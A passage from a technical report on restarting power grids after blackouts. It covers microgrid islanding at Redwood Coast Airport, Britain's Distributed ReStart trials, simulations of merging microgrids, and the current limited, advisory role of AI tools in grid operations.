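| Boundary | Wherever overloaded equipment tripped | One switch, chosen in advance |
| Supply at separation | About 1,800 MW short | Battery rated at seven times peak demand |
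| Demand inside | About 2,300 MW | About 160 kW on average |
| Result | Collapse within 780 milliseconds | Nearly 15 hours of supply |

The microgrid also ran for about eight hours during a storm in January 2023. According to Microgrid Knowledge's *Earthquakes?*, the microgrid's power helped the Coast Guard fly a rescue during one separation from the grid that winter.

Microgrids without such a large battery have to shed demand as they separate. The amount is

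P_shed ≥ P_import − P_spare

where P_import is the power flowing in just before the switch opens, and P_spare is the extra output that local sources can deliver immediately. A village importing 400 kW with 250 kW to spare must drop at least 150 kW. Its controller can calculate this figure continuously and disconnect chosen customers at the same moment as the boundary switch, which leaves much less for the frequency relays to do. Unlike those relays, it needs a working link to the customers' breakers.

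### Control levels and the links they need

Once the microgrid is alone, its control tasks fall into three levels. Engineers call them primary, secondary and tertiary.

| Level | Job | Usual speed | Communications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Hold voltage and frequency, share load between units | Milliseconds to seconds | None |
| Secondary | Return voltage and frequency to normal, correct the sharing | Seconds to minutes | Usually between units; none if one unit does the job |
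| Tertiary | Plan charging, trade electricity, save energy for the night | Minutes to hours | Usually with forecasts, markets or a grid operator |

A microgrid can keep supplying electricity after losing the tertiary level. At Redwood, the mobile data connection failed repeatedly and interrupted electricity trading, but Zoellick and colleagues do not list it among the causes of failed separations. During a long outage, someone would still have to monitor the battery and decide which customers to cut off.

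A microgrid can also run for hours without secondary control if its primary controls are stable. Switching to island mode is more demanding. Redwood's battery receives a signal from PG&E's controller when the circuit separates, so a seamless switch depends on a local communication link. The battery doesn't need that link to hold the frequency afterwards.

Frequency can replace some data links. When the Redwood battery is nearly full, its controls raise the frequency. Electric cars at four two-way chargers respond by drawing more power, and then the 300 kW solar array reduces its output. When the battery is low, the controls lower the frequency, and the cars feed power back. The chargers only have to measure the frequency at their own terminals.

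### Sharing load by droop alone

Several grid-forming inverters can divide the work by the droop rule that generators use. Take one inverter of 500 kW and another of 250 kW, both with 1% droop on a 60 Hz system, and 300 kW of demand. Because both measure the same frequency, both settle at the same fraction of their rating:

P₁ / 500 = P₂ / 250 = (f₀ − f) / (R × f₀)

P₁ + P₂ = 300

Each inverter runs at 40% of its rating, so the larger one supplies 200 kW and the smaller one 100 kW. If demand doubles to 600 kW, they supply 400 kW and 200 kW.

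As with generators, the drawback is an offset in frequency. At 300 kW the frequency settles at 60 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 60 = 59.76 Hz, and at 600 kW it falls to 59.52 Hz. Most equipment tolerates this, although clocks that count cycles lose about 14 seconds an hour at 300 kW. A person or a secondary controller has to correct the offset before the microgrid can rejoin the grid.

Reactive power is harder to share than active power. Each inverter lowers its voltage as it supplies more reactive power, but voltage also drops along the cables, so inverters at different points measure different voltages.

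Suppose the inverters can supply 300 and 150 kVAr (kilovolt-amperes reactive), and each lowers its voltage by 5% at full reactive output. Customers need 150 kVAr. The larger inverter stands next to them, while the smaller one is at the end of a cable that loses 2% of the voltage at its full reactive output. Perfect sharing would be 100 and 50 kVAr. If q₁ and q₂ are the fractions of reactive rating in use, the voltages at the customers match when

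5 × q₁ = (5 + 2) × q₂

300 × q₁ + 150 × q₂ = 150

The larger inverter then supplies about 111 kVAr and the smaller one 39 kVAr, with the customers' voltage about 1.8% low. Doubling the voltage droop to 10% improves the split to 106 and 44 kVAr but leaves the voltage 3.5% low. More accurate sharing therefore means lower voltage, unless designers add communications.

Long low-voltage cables cause a further problem because they are mostly resistive, which makes real power depend on voltage as well. Engineers can reduce this effect by programming an inverter to act as if it had an extra coil at its output.

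A wrong setting can disable droop. In the Czech incident, the Ledvice 4 unit had its droop set to 0%, although the grid code calls for 4 to 10% in island operation. In theory, the smallest frequency error would then drive the unit to full output or to zero. Its output oscillated after the first line failed. The unit did not have to pass the regular tests that might have exposed the setting, because it was on the distribution network and the grid operator buys island operation only from stations on the transmission grid.

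### Faults too small for the relays

The shortage of fault current that troubles restoration islands is worse in a microgrid fed by an inverter. A short circuit on a normal distribution line often draws over 1,000 amperes, but the Redwood battery's rated current on its 12,000-volt circuit is only

I = S / (√3 × V) = 2,300,000 / (1.73 × 12,000) ≈ 111 amperes

At 1.2 times its rating, the battery would deliver about 133 amperes. A relay set to trip at 400 amperes would not trip, and the fault would continue until the battery shut itself down.

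Redwood has some room for a lower relay setting because its peak demand is only about 16 amperes. The threshold must be above 16 amperes but well below 133, and the relay must switch to it when the island forms. A microgrid whose demand is close to its battery's rating doesn't have this room. It can use relays that respond to low or unbalanced voltage, or relays that compare the current at both ends of a line, which need communications. A small network may shut down completely for any internal fault. Engineers can also add a spinning machine, which briefly supplies several times its rated current.

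Calculations like these assume that the inverter performs as its maker specified. Before the field tests, PG&E's laboratory connected the real controllers and a small battery inverter to a computer model of the circuit. The inverter delivered less fault current than specified, and Tesla, the supplier, had to revise its software. Zoellick and colleagues still want more research on protection for microgrids fed by inverters.

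The same current limit can prevent a motor from starting. The two inverters in the droop example could together deliver perhaps 900 kVA for a few seconds, too little to start a 100 kW pump directly. The voltage would sag, the pump might stall, and other customers could lose power. A soft starter or a variable-speed drive reduces the starting current and usually costs less than a larger inverter.

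### When the controller fails

Redwood tried to separate from the grid 74 times. The 63 successful attempts supplied power for a total of 71.8 hours, and the other 11 (about 15%) failed. Three failures came from the missing grounding transformer, one from a problem on PG&E's system, and seven from control commands that arrived at the wrong time, although the battery had energy and the switches worked.

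The engineers have since changed the software. If the change fixed the timing errors, the same record without them would show four failures in 74, or about 5%. A similar problem had already occurred in field tests, where an undersized processor responded too slowly and caused handovers to fail. The engineers replaced it with a faster one.

Safety features can also stop an island from forming. If the controls detect a failed device, a broken link or abnormal conditions, they halt automatic operation and alert the operators. A change to the key controllers' code or settings disables the system until PG&E reauthorises it. These precautions protect repair crews and equipment, but a blackout could occur before someone has cleared an alarm.

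For such problems, Redwood has a team of four on-call engineers, manual controls and the two old diesel generators, which have their own transfer switches. The generators provided emergency power in the 11 failed separations, but only to the airport terminal and the air station. If a generator fails to start 2% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the microgrid, the chance that the microgrid and that generator both fail in a given separation is 0.15 × 0.02, or 0.3%. A second microgrid controller running the same software would offer much less protection against a timing error.

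A microgrid that is already running as an island can be designed to keep running without its central controller. Designers can program the battery to hold voltage and frequency using its last safe settings if the controller stops, and give site staff a way to open the boundary switch and restart the battery by hand. They should test both with the controller switched off, because a manual mode that sends its commands through the controller's processor won't work when that processor fails.

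### How large a battery the airport needs

The size of a battery depends on the demand, the length of the outage and the charge left when the outage begins. For a critical load of average power P over t hours,

E = P × t / [(s − s_min) × η × a]

Here E is the battery's rated energy, s is its charge when the grid fails, s_min is the charge operators hold in reserve, η is the discharge efficiency, and a is the share of the battery's original capacity left after aging.

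Customers on the airport and Coast Guard circuit need 4,200 kWh to draw 175 kW for 24 hours with no sun. This example assumes 95% efficiency and a 10% reserve so that the battery can still power its own controls and restart. An old battery has 80% of its capacity left.

| Charge when the grid fails | Battery needed for 24 hours, allowing for age | Time the actual 8,870 kWh battery would last when new |
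|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,100 kWh | 43 hours |
| 60% | 11,100 kWh | 24 hours |
| 40% | 18,400 kWh | 14 hours |

According to Cal Poly Humboldt's *100% Renewable Microgrid 'Takes Off' at the Redwood Coast Airport*, the microgrid can provide up to 24 hours of backup in the worst solar conditions. Under those assumptions, providing 24 hours requires the owner to keep a new battery at least 60% charged. The owner uses the battery to trade electricity for money, so its charge varies from hour to hour. The owner can fill it before a forecast storm but gets no warning of an earthquake.

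Relying on solar power to make up the difference would be unwise. Faulty converters limited the larger array to about 11% of its expected output until the end of 2024, and both arrays together produced only 167 kWh during the December 2022 separations. A better fallback is a list of customers to disconnect as the battery runs down. If operators could halve demand, the remaining energy would last twice as long.

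The inverter must be sized separately, based on peak power. Peak demand on the circuit is 330 kW. If demand doubled after a dark restart, the inverter would have to supply 660 kW, plus a margin for starting motors, so about 1,000 kW would probably be enough. Redwood's inverter is more than twice that size because the owner wanted to sell electricity, and the extra capacity also provides more fault current.

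### Synchronising back

When power returns, the Redwood controls wait until the grid's voltage at the boundary has been stable for a while. They then synchronise the battery with the grid and close the recloser, and the battery goes back to following the grid. When the disturbance is brief, the separation usually lasts about 15 minutes.

If the equipment that synchronizes the microgrid with the grid fails, operators can still reconnect the two. They shut down the battery, let the circuit go dark, and close the recloser to supply it from the grid. Customers lose power briefly, but synchronization is unnecessary because the microgrid is no longer live.

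## Restarting the wider grid from local networks

The Redwood microgrid stays behind its boundary switch until the main grid returns. A local island can also help restore that grid by energising the dead network around it, one section at a time.

In Britain, power normally flows down from 400,000 or 275,000 volts, through 132,000 and 33,000 volts, to the 11,000-volt lines that feed neighbourhoods. An island that starts on a local network expands in the opposite direction, from lower to higher voltages. Its first power source, called the anchor, has to set voltage and frequency, so it is either a conventional generator or a grid-forming battery. Before the anchor starts, staff isolate the surrounding network, make sure that network has a connection to earth, and switch the relays to settings suited to small fault currents.

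The anchor then energises nearby lines and transformers. Wind and solar farms that need an existing voltage to follow can join as "top-up" generators, and staff add customers in small blocks as output grows. Finally, the island energises a transformer that connects it to the transmission grid, through which it can reach another island or a large power station. A gas turbine station needs at most about 2% of its output to start, so a small island can restart a station that produces far more power than the island does.

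### Britain's live trials

The Distributed ReStart project tested parts of this sequence on real networks in Scotland. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, worked on it with SP Energy Networks, a Scottish network company, until October 2023. The main record is *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 3* (2023). DERs, or distributed energy resources, are generators and batteries on local networks. The dates of the first two trials come from National Grid ESO.

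| Trial | Anchor | Network energised |
|---|---|---|
| Galloway, April 2022 (final phase) | Hydroelectric units of 15 and 13 MVA, used separately | About 60 km of 132,000-volt line, and two 240 MVA transformers up to 275,000 volts |
| Chapelcross, June 2022 | Biomass station of about 53 MVA | 25 km of 33,000-volt cable, and a 240 MVA transformer up to 400,000 volts |
| Redhouse, June 2023 | Battery of 11.6 MVA (8 MW, 8 MWh) | A 90 MVA transformer and 10.6 km of 132,000-volt line |

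In Galloway, the 13 MVA unit also ran a stable island with turbines from two wind farms. The work required coordination between two control rooms and many people in the field, according to Current News' *Electricity network restarted from renewables in successful SPEN trial*.

Preparation also took a long time. Engineers postponed the Redhouse trial from early 2022 to June 2023 because a study had found that opening circuit breakers on such a weak network could cause overvoltages beyond the breakers' ratings. They installed three devices to damp the surges. They also stored a second group of settings in the relays, so the relays could switch to it when the island formed. A utility could store these settings in advance for a real blackout.

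During the Redhouse trial, SP Energy Networks supplied customers by other routes, and a load bank, which draws an adjustable amount of power, replaced their demand. The trial therefore did not test the surge in demand that follows a long outage.

### Battery against diesel at Redhouse

The Redhouse engineers also connected a 5 MVA diesel generator. Adding 1.5 MW of demand pulled its frequency down to 47.5 Hz, the lowest they would accept. The battery took a 4 MW step, the most the load bank could apply at once, and responded within 60 milliseconds. With the battery's droop set to 1%, frequency dipped no lower than about 49.65 Hz. The 4 MW step was half the battery's capacity, whereas Distributed ReStart expects a typical spinning generator to handle steps of 10 to 20% of its capacity.

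The diesel did better at energising large equipment. The table shows how often each source alone succeeded in energising the 90 MVA transformer and the 132,000-volt line together. In half the attempts, a relay timed the breaker to close at the point in the voltage cycle that causes the least inrush current.

| Source | Untimed closing | Timed closing |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator, 5 MVA | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
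| Battery, 11.6 MVA | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the diesel's untimed attempts, the voltage fell from 33,000 to about 25,000 volts and then recovered. The battery failed once when undervoltage relays opened and once when its inverters tripped. Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is consistent with the strict current limit of inverters. The timing relay is a fairly simple remedy, although it needs upkeep. During the trial, one breaker began to close slightly faster, and the engineers had to correct the relay's settings.

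When the battery ran in grid-following mode with its own droop control, its output and the diesel generator's began to oscillate, and the swings grew until engineers disconnected the battery. They tried ten combinations of settings, and the best one had the battery respond to a one-second average of its measurements and kept 500 kW of demand connected. Distributed ReStart recommends giving a grid-following battery a fixed output instead. Engineers therefore have to test sources together before relying on droop to share load between them.

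### The zone controller

ESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2024/2025* describes a purely manual restart from small generators as slow and hard to manage. The equipment maker GE therefore built a prototype controller for the project. According to NESO, the controller automatically creates and stabilises a local island under the direction of a control-room engineer.

The controller keeps some adjustable demand or battery output in reserve. In one test, the diesel tripped while producing 1 MW, and the load bank dropped its 0.6 MW of demand within 0.86 seconds. The same method could help a weak anchor supply a larger block of customers, because the load bank can switch off as the customers connect. A slower function then restores the reserve.

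The controller also helped reconnect the island to the main grid. Engineers deliberately moved the island's voltage and frequency away from the grid's, and the control room signalled the controller to match them again. The breaker closed when the frequencies differed by 0.06 Hz and the phase angles by 7.5°.

The tests exposed some faults. In droop mode, the battery responded only to the controller's power commands, not to its voltage and frequency commands. Two of the controller's functions also worked against each other. When the battery was nearly at its charge limit, one function added demand until frequency fell to 49.7 Hz, then the other removed it, and the cycle repeated. The island kept running, but the cycling would be a nuisance if the adjustable demand came from real customers.

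### From trials to restoration zones

The project's main proposal was the distribution restoration zone, a part of the local network with an anchor, usually some top-up generators, and an agreed plan for restarting it. NESO has used its restoration model to estimate how much these zones would help. The last column applies NESO's percentages to the model's average of 33.7 hours to restore 60% of demand.

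| Firm output from zones in each region | Reduction in time to 60% | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | about 12% | 29.7 hours |
| 1 GW | about 21% | 26.6 hours |

Neither amount would bring the average below the required 24 hours without other improvements. Both are far more than a typical zone can supply, since NESO expects the generators in a zone to produce perhaps only tens of megawatts. At 50 MW per zone, supplying 1 GW in each of the seven regions would take 140 zones.

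A "firm" 1 GW requires more than twenty 50 MW zones, because some zones will fail to start. If each zone works 80% of the time, independently of the others, twenty would deliver 800 MW on average. Under those assumptions, a region would need 29 zones to be 95% sure of 1 GW, or about 200 across the country.

Britain will have very few local restart zones by the end of 2026. The contracts awarded for the South East in December 2023 included one zone, with one anchor generator and one top-up generator. In the tender for the four northern regions, ESO counted 66 potential contractors on the transmission grid and three on local networks. Neither network companies nor generators have to create or join a zone, and ESO listed the risk that the companies might lack confidence in setting up zone controllers.

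Small generators are also poorly prepared for a long blackout. Unlike large stations, they do not have to stay ready to restart for 72 hours, and NESO reports that they lack robust communications. NESO cannot normally see what is happening on local networks, so it needs a data link to each network company's control room. ESO planned to have the last three of these links working between June and October 2024. In its January 2026 draft, NESO moved the physical connections to the first half of 2026.

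One network company has proposed adding generators without restoration contracts to its zones, which could raise the zones' output above 1 GW. NESO does not expect the details to be complete before 2028. NESO's plan for meeting the national standard does not depend on the zones, and it rates the impact of getting little or nothing from them by December 2026 at only two out of five.

### Two simulations of merging microgrids

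The British trials each built one island at a time. Researchers at Iowa State University have simulated the next stage, in which several islands form, grow and merge. Two of their 2025 studies use versions of the same standard computer model of an American distribution circuit with 123 connection points. Both studies start with two grid-forming batteries and divide the circuit into 11 blocks.

Both studies use model predictive control, in which a central program plans the switching for the next few hours, carries out only the first step, then collects new data and plans again. The method is conventional mathematical optimisation, not machine learning.

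Zheng, Maharjan and Wang (2025), in *Grid Edge Intelligence-Assisted Model Predictive Framework for Black Start of Distribution Systems*, examined how much households could help restart a distribution system. Each participating house has solar panels, a battery and a controller. Every 15 minutes, the controller sends the utility the range of power the house could draw or supply, and the utility sends back a target within that range.

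In the simulation, the restart begins at 9:00 and every block has power by 10:00. The two islands merge at 10:15, and the combined network joins the main grid at noon. With controllers in all the houses, the network supplies 6.44 MWh, 20% more than the 5.36 MWh it supplies when only 15% have them. These totals may be unreliable, because the paper lists the two starting batteries at only 24.5 kW each, about the peak demand of two of its houses.

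In *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids*, Bai, Maharjan and Wang (2025) studied the inrush current of the many small transformers that supply customers. After each round of planning, their program estimates this current and checks whether it would melt a fuse or open a recloser. If so, the program lowers the battery's voltage or delays some of the switching, then plans again.

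The program's first plan for 9:00 would have put 1,362 amperes through a fuse that melts at 1,200. To avoid this, the program cut the voltage in places to 80% of normal. It later held back three switches to keep the reclosers closed. Even so, all the blocks had power by 10:00, and the two islands merged at 11:00. The estimates of inrush current were within 8% of those from a more detailed simulation.

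However, the batteries might fail before the fuses do. The standard version of this circuit runs at 4,160 volts, at which the larger battery's rated current is

I = 2,294,000 / (1.73 × 4,160) ≈ 320 amperes

That is about 450 amperes at the peak of the cycle. An inverter that tolerates 1.5 times its rating could supply a peak of less than 700 amperes, about half the current the fuse would have carried in the model. A real battery would probably reach its limit first, as the one at Redhouse did. Some home solar inverters would also disconnect at 80% voltage.

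The two programs depend on a great deal of information and remote control:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Central optimiser | Chooses switching and a power target for each house | Chooses switching and battery voltage |
| Forecasts | Solar output and demand | Solar output, demand and the main grid's return |
| Data links | Two-way link to every participating house, and remote switches | Live network measurements, and remote switches and batteries |
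| What is real | Nothing; the whole test is a simulation | Nothing; a second simulation checks the inrush estimates |

Neither study simulates the loss of a data link, though home internet connections may well fail in a blackout. The 15% case gives only a rough idea of the effect, because a house that loses its link may behave differently from one that never had a controller.

The methods may also be hard to apply to a whole city. In *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review by the same university group, Shi, Li and colleagues found that most existing methods cover one substation and a few circuits. A city can have dozens of circuits and thousands of connection points, which makes it much harder to find a good plan quickly enough.

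### Many small sources or a few large ones

Shi and colleagues argue for starting with local sources because storm damage can easily cut the long route from a large power station to its customers. A local battery can supply a hospital even if every transmission line in the region is down. With more starting points, losing one generator also matters less, unless a shared fault stops them all.

Small sources are much less useful for rebuilding the high-voltage grid. Reaching 275,000 or 400,000 volts at a transformer, as the Scottish trials did, is easier than energising a long line at that voltage. Suppose a 13 MVA generator can absorb about 4 MVAr of reactive power, and an 11.6 MVA battery with no customers almost its whole rating. Ignoring the transformers, they could hold down the voltage on roughly these lengths of overhead line:

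| Line voltage | 13 MVA generator | 11.6 MVA battery |
|---|---|---|
| 132,000 volts | 80 km | 230 km |
| 275,000 volts | 15 km | 43 km |
| 400,000 volts | 7 km | 19 km |

The 60 km of 132,000-volt line in Galloway is consistent with the first figure. At 400,000 volts, either source could energise only a short line to a nearby power station.

Every zone also adds work, because someone has to isolate it, change its relay settings, watch its battery charge and eventually synchronise it with its neighbours. At Redhouse, the relay at the far end of the 132,000-volt line could not detect the island's small fault currents until engineers changed how it worked. Studying 140 or 200 zones in this way would take years, and each zone would need new tests whenever its equipment changed.

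Small sources are probably best used to supply important local customers and to start a larger station nearby. Large stations are better suited to energising the main transmission routes. In a region where no large station can start itself, local zones may be the only way to begin the restart without outside help.

### A central controller or local rules

A zone controller monitors the whole island, so it can choose which source should respond and prepare the island for reconnection. But it depends on communications. The Redhouse prototype needed links to the battery, the load bank and measuring devices at four places. If the controller fails, the anchor can keep holding voltage and frequency, but staff have to take over the controller's other tasks.

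Each switch could instead follow a fixed rule based on its own measurements. It could close onto a dead section once the voltage on its live side had been steady for a minute and the frequency was high enough. Frequency shows how much capacity remains: if every source on a 50 Hz system has 4% droop, they are half loaded at 49 Hz. Giving each switch a different delay would keep two from closing at once.

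Researchers have already proposed restoration of this kind. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Banerjee and colleagues on restoring networked microgrids with sensing and protection units that need no communications. Shi and colleagues list autonomous restoration as a subject for future research, but they mean local controllers that learn and coordinate with one another, which is very different from a fixed rule in a relay.

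Fixed rules can endanger repair crews, because a switch's own voltage reading does not show whether anyone is working on the dead side. At Redhouse, for example, the island collapsed after an untimed attempt to energise the large transformer and line while the battery and diesel generator were running together. The battery restarted by itself 52 seconds later and re-energised part of the test network. Distributed ReStart concluded that the battery should have stayed off until operators knew the state of the network.

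Joining islands by local rules is even harder. Two islands with 4% droop, one loaded to 20% of its capacity and the other to 70%, would run at 49.6 and 48.6 Hz, much too far apart for a check relay to let the breaker close. If the anchor in each island corrected its own frequency to 50 Hz, the difference might shrink to 0.01 Hz. The islands would then come into phase every 100 seconds, and the relay could close the breaker at the right moment. Once connected, the two anchors would conflict if both kept correcting the frequency without droop, so one would have to detect the connection from its own measurements and change to droop.

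The trials and simulations leave most of these steps untested without communications:

| Step | How engineers or researchers did it | Shown without communications? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold voltage and frequency | The Redhouse battery's own controls | Yes |
| Share load between sources | Droop, after engineers changed the settings | Yes, for two sources at one site |
| Energise the next section | Remote switching at Redhouse; central optimiser in the simulations | No |
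| Add customers in blocks | Load bank at Redhouse; central optimiser in the simulations | No |
| Rejoin a live grid | Zone controller and control room at Redhouse, with a local check relay | Only the final check |
| Merge two growing islands | Central optimiser, in simulation only | No |

People could carry out the untested steps without a zone controller by using a written plan and a radio, but they would still need communications. They would also have to work more slowly than the simulated programs, which energised a whole circuit in an hour.

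## What software and AI now do in restoration

The programs in those simulations use conventional optimisation, and AI has so far played little part in real restorations. As of the end of 2026, grid operators use AI mainly to predict demand, sort through documents and summarise data. As far as public accounts show, people still choose the steps of a black start and their order.

### Four uses of AI on the grid

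Forecasting is the most established use. Machine-learning programs use patterns in past demand and weather to predict demand or wind output. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that two American power companies saved $20 million by making better choices about which power stations to run, and up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar forecasting and programs that could give operators recommendations in real time.

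These forecasts may be much less accurate after a national blackout, because a program trained on ordinary days has no examples of one. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn that models trained on past data can fail when grid conditions change. Engineers can train models on simulated events instead, but simulations often leave out unusual cases.

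AI also summarises information. A large disturbance sets off many alarms at once, and operators have to find the few that matter. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from an American electricity research institute, presents the assistant aLLarMa. An operator asks a question in plain English, the program retrieves the matching alarms, and a language model explains them. EPRI keeps the grid data separate from the model and says this eliminates invented answers. That is a strong claim, since the model still writes the explanation. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions.

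California's grid operator, CAISO, is trying out an assistant called Genie. It reads reports of out-of-service equipment, compares them with network and weather data, and helps staff judge the effect on the grid. Staff use this to schedule outages, which is a different job from restoring a dead grid. Operators were testing its four AI agents separately in July 2025 and hoped to have the pilot in CAISO's systems by December, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, the description of a 2026 conference session, still describes Genie as under development.

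Most software that advises on switching is at the research stage. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, an NLR system that pairs a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the live grid. Such a simulation can test a switching step before anyone carries it out. The US Department of Energy is now funding more tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

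National Grid Electricity Transmission is studying a digital twin for restoration. Its aims include analysing local restoration plans during an event, advising engineers and changing relay settings as the network changes (Ding, 2025, *DELIVER*). The last would help with the small fault currents on a new island.

AI rarely acts directly. Stewart and colleagues cite a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, reroute power and send out crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 per outage. Their white paper does not separate AI's contribution from that of automatic switching, which utilities used long before AI. Rerouting also needs a live circuit nearby, so the system could not restart a dead grid.

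Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, writes that PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, uses an AI tool to review applications from new power stations but is not considering autonomous operation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results and poor audit trails are holding back utilities' use of AI. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. Investigators would need that information after a failed restart.

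| Tool | Use | Latest known status | Intended for restoration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, CAISO | Summaries | In development, 2026 | No |
| aLLarMa, EPRI | Summaries and basic suggestions | Free demonstration, March 2026 | No |
| eGridGPT, NLR | Advice | Research platform, 2024 | No |
| DELIVER, National Grid | Advice and relay settings | Feasibility study, November 2025 | Yes, but its stated aims do not mention AI |
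| Restoration Decision Support Tool, NESO | Advice on routes | Launch planned for late 2026 | Yes, but NESO's description does not mention AI |
| Entergy Louisiana's system | Action | In service | Ordinary outages only |

### Britain's Restoration Decision Support Tool

Of these tools, NESO's is the closest to being used in a national restart. According to NESO, it will combine live measurements from the control room's energy management system with stored measurements, forecasts and the agreed restoration plans. It will then recommend routes for energising the network and display the condition of each zone. NESO hopes this will reduce the mental load on its engineers and help prevent fatigue.

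A program can recommend routes without AI. Suppose that step i on a route has a chance pᵢ of failing and adds Qᵢ of reactive power. The program looks for the route with the highest value of

P(success) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

among those that satisfy

Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ ≤ Q_max

where Q_max is the reactive power that the running generators can absorb. Take the 100 MW generator from the earlier examples, with its limit of 33 MVAr, and a 2% chance of failure at each step.

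| Route | Reactive power | Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km at 400,000 volts | 18 MVAr | 5 | 90% |
| 90 km at 275,000 volts | 24 MVAr | 3 | 94% |
| 60 km at 400,000 volts | 36 MVAr | 2 | 96%, but over the limit |

The program would choose the 275,000-volt route, and an engineer could check the choice by hand. NESO's tool may use a different method. NESO promotes AI elsewhere, for example in its Volta programme, which Ahmadi's *Volta programme* describes as AI-powered dispatch of renewables. The restoration tool has no such label, which suggests but does not prove that it is conventional software.

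The tool has taken years to develop. National Grid ESO's *Assurance Framework for 2024/25* listed choosing a supplier as a task to complete. By January 2026 NESO had signed a contract and planned to test a first version between April and June, then bring it into the control room between October and December. (NESO calls those last three months "Q3 2026" because it counts its quarters from April.) The remaining functions would take another two years. Even if NESO keeps to this schedule, engineers will have had the tool for at most three months when the restoration standard takes effect on 31 December.

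NESO rates the likelihood of a delay beyond that date at four out of five, but its impact at one, the lowest score. If the tool is late, the control room will use manual processes, so NESO is not relying on the tool to meet the standard. Its engineers completed two training exercises against the restoration targets in 2025, before they had the tool.

The low score is weaker evidence about a restart without any software, because "manual" here means working without one advisory program. Engineers would still have their energy management system, and NESO assumes that SCADA will work for 72 hours. The score also concerns readiness for a deadline, so it does not show that engineers would work as quickly or make as few mistakes without the tool.

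Manual work also needs enough people. NESO rates the risk of an industry staff shortage at three for likelihood and four for impact, citing high turnover and a growing workload. One of its remedies is to let former control-room staff keep their authorisation.

The impact score could also rise, because NESO expects to rely on the tool more as the number of restoration plans grows. Its timetable includes blackout exercises with and without the tool. Running the same scenario both ways would let NESO measure how much time the tool saves and how well engineers manage without it.

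### An AI that needs the grid it is restarting

The most capable AI models usually run in remote data centres. To use one, a control room needs a powered data centre, a working telecommunications link, and its own electricity and measurements. A blackout can remove any of these. If operators cannot restore power without the AI, and the AI cannot run until power returns, restoration cannot begin. A steam plant has the same problem with station service, the electricity it needs to run its own equipment before it can generate.

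Large data centres usually have diesel generators that can keep them running for a time in a blackout, and one outside the blackout area keeps its normal supply. The communications link to the data centre is harder to protect because it passes through many sites, each with its own batteries. NESO warns that mobile and landline telephones may work only briefly after a national blackout, and in Spain's blackout the voice systems of some electricity distributors and generators failed.

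If the parts fail independently, the chance that the AI is available is the product of their chances of working. If the data centre has a 95% chance of working, the link 80%, and the control room's power and measurements together 88%, a remote AI would have a 67% chance of being available, compared with 88% for one in the control room. Operators could reconnect the data centre early, but a large one can draw 100 MW, the entire output of the generator in the earlier examples.

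Stewart and colleagues compare places where AI can run and match each to functions by how serious a failure would be. The second column of the table adds what would have to keep working during a blackout.

| Where the AI runs | What must keep working | Suitable functions, by consequence of failure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Remote data centre and link | Low | Delays, and rules on sharing grid data |
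| Private data centre | Data centre and link | Medium to high | Slower updates |
| Utility's own site | Local power and measurements | Moderate to high | Cost and upkeep |
| Substation or field device | The device and its battery | High | Limited computing power |

The rating for private data centres looks generous for restoration, because a private data centre can depend on a long-distance link as a public one does. Genie runs in its maker's private data centres, according to OATI's *Latitude Media*, a company post about the pilot. Staff who use it to schedule outages could probably manage without it for a day, but operators restarting the grid might not be able to wait that long.

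EPRI's aLLarMa uses a language model that anyone can download, and it can run on a local server or a laptop without an internet connection. Over 72 hours, a laptop drawing 100 watts uses about 7 kWh, and a server drawing 5 kW uses 360 kWh, which a small diesel generator could supply with about 100 litres of fuel. Getting data is a bigger problem than supplying power, because without SCADA a local model would receive no new alarms from distant substations. It could only search stored plans or work from what staff typed in.

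AI can also help before a blackout. EPRI is developing Raphson, an assistant whose AI agents run grid simulations, including studies of whether relays will respond correctly to faults. Such an assistant might shorten the years of work needed to study 140 or 200 local restart zones. Engineers could check the results and store the settings in the relays, which would need no AI during the restart.

### The case for AI coordination

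The number of small generators is the main reason to want more automation. NESO's 12 local plans, each adding a demand block every ten minutes, would produce 72 switching steps an hour, or one every 50 seconds. At the same pace, 140 local zones would produce 840, or one about every four seconds. No control room could approve that many steps one at a time. Network companies can divide the work, but someone still has to notice when a step in one zone will cause trouble in another.

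Conventional optimisers can plan many of these steps if they have complete data. In a real blackout, much of the information comes from telephone calls and crews' notes. A language model could turn these into data for an optimiser and flag contradictions, such as two reports that give different positions for the same breaker. This may be a better use of AI than letting it choose the sequence.

Fatigue is another reason to use software, which could keep checking every step after the staff had tired. Restoring 60% of demand in Spain took about as long as a full shift, and a complete restoration in Britain could take days. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and operators' mental load among the problems that AI might ease. Blackwell and Dytham (2026), in *EIP161*, say that the move to low-carbon generation is increasing the amount of data NESO's operators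 receive.

AI might also speed up the sequence, but the gain depends on what causes the delays. Suppose operators spend two of the ten minutes between blocks deciding what to connect. If AI made those decisions instantly, operators following the 12 plans could connect about 1,950 blocks in the first 24 hours instead of 1,560, a gain of 25%. There would be no gain if operators already decide while they wait for the generators to settle.

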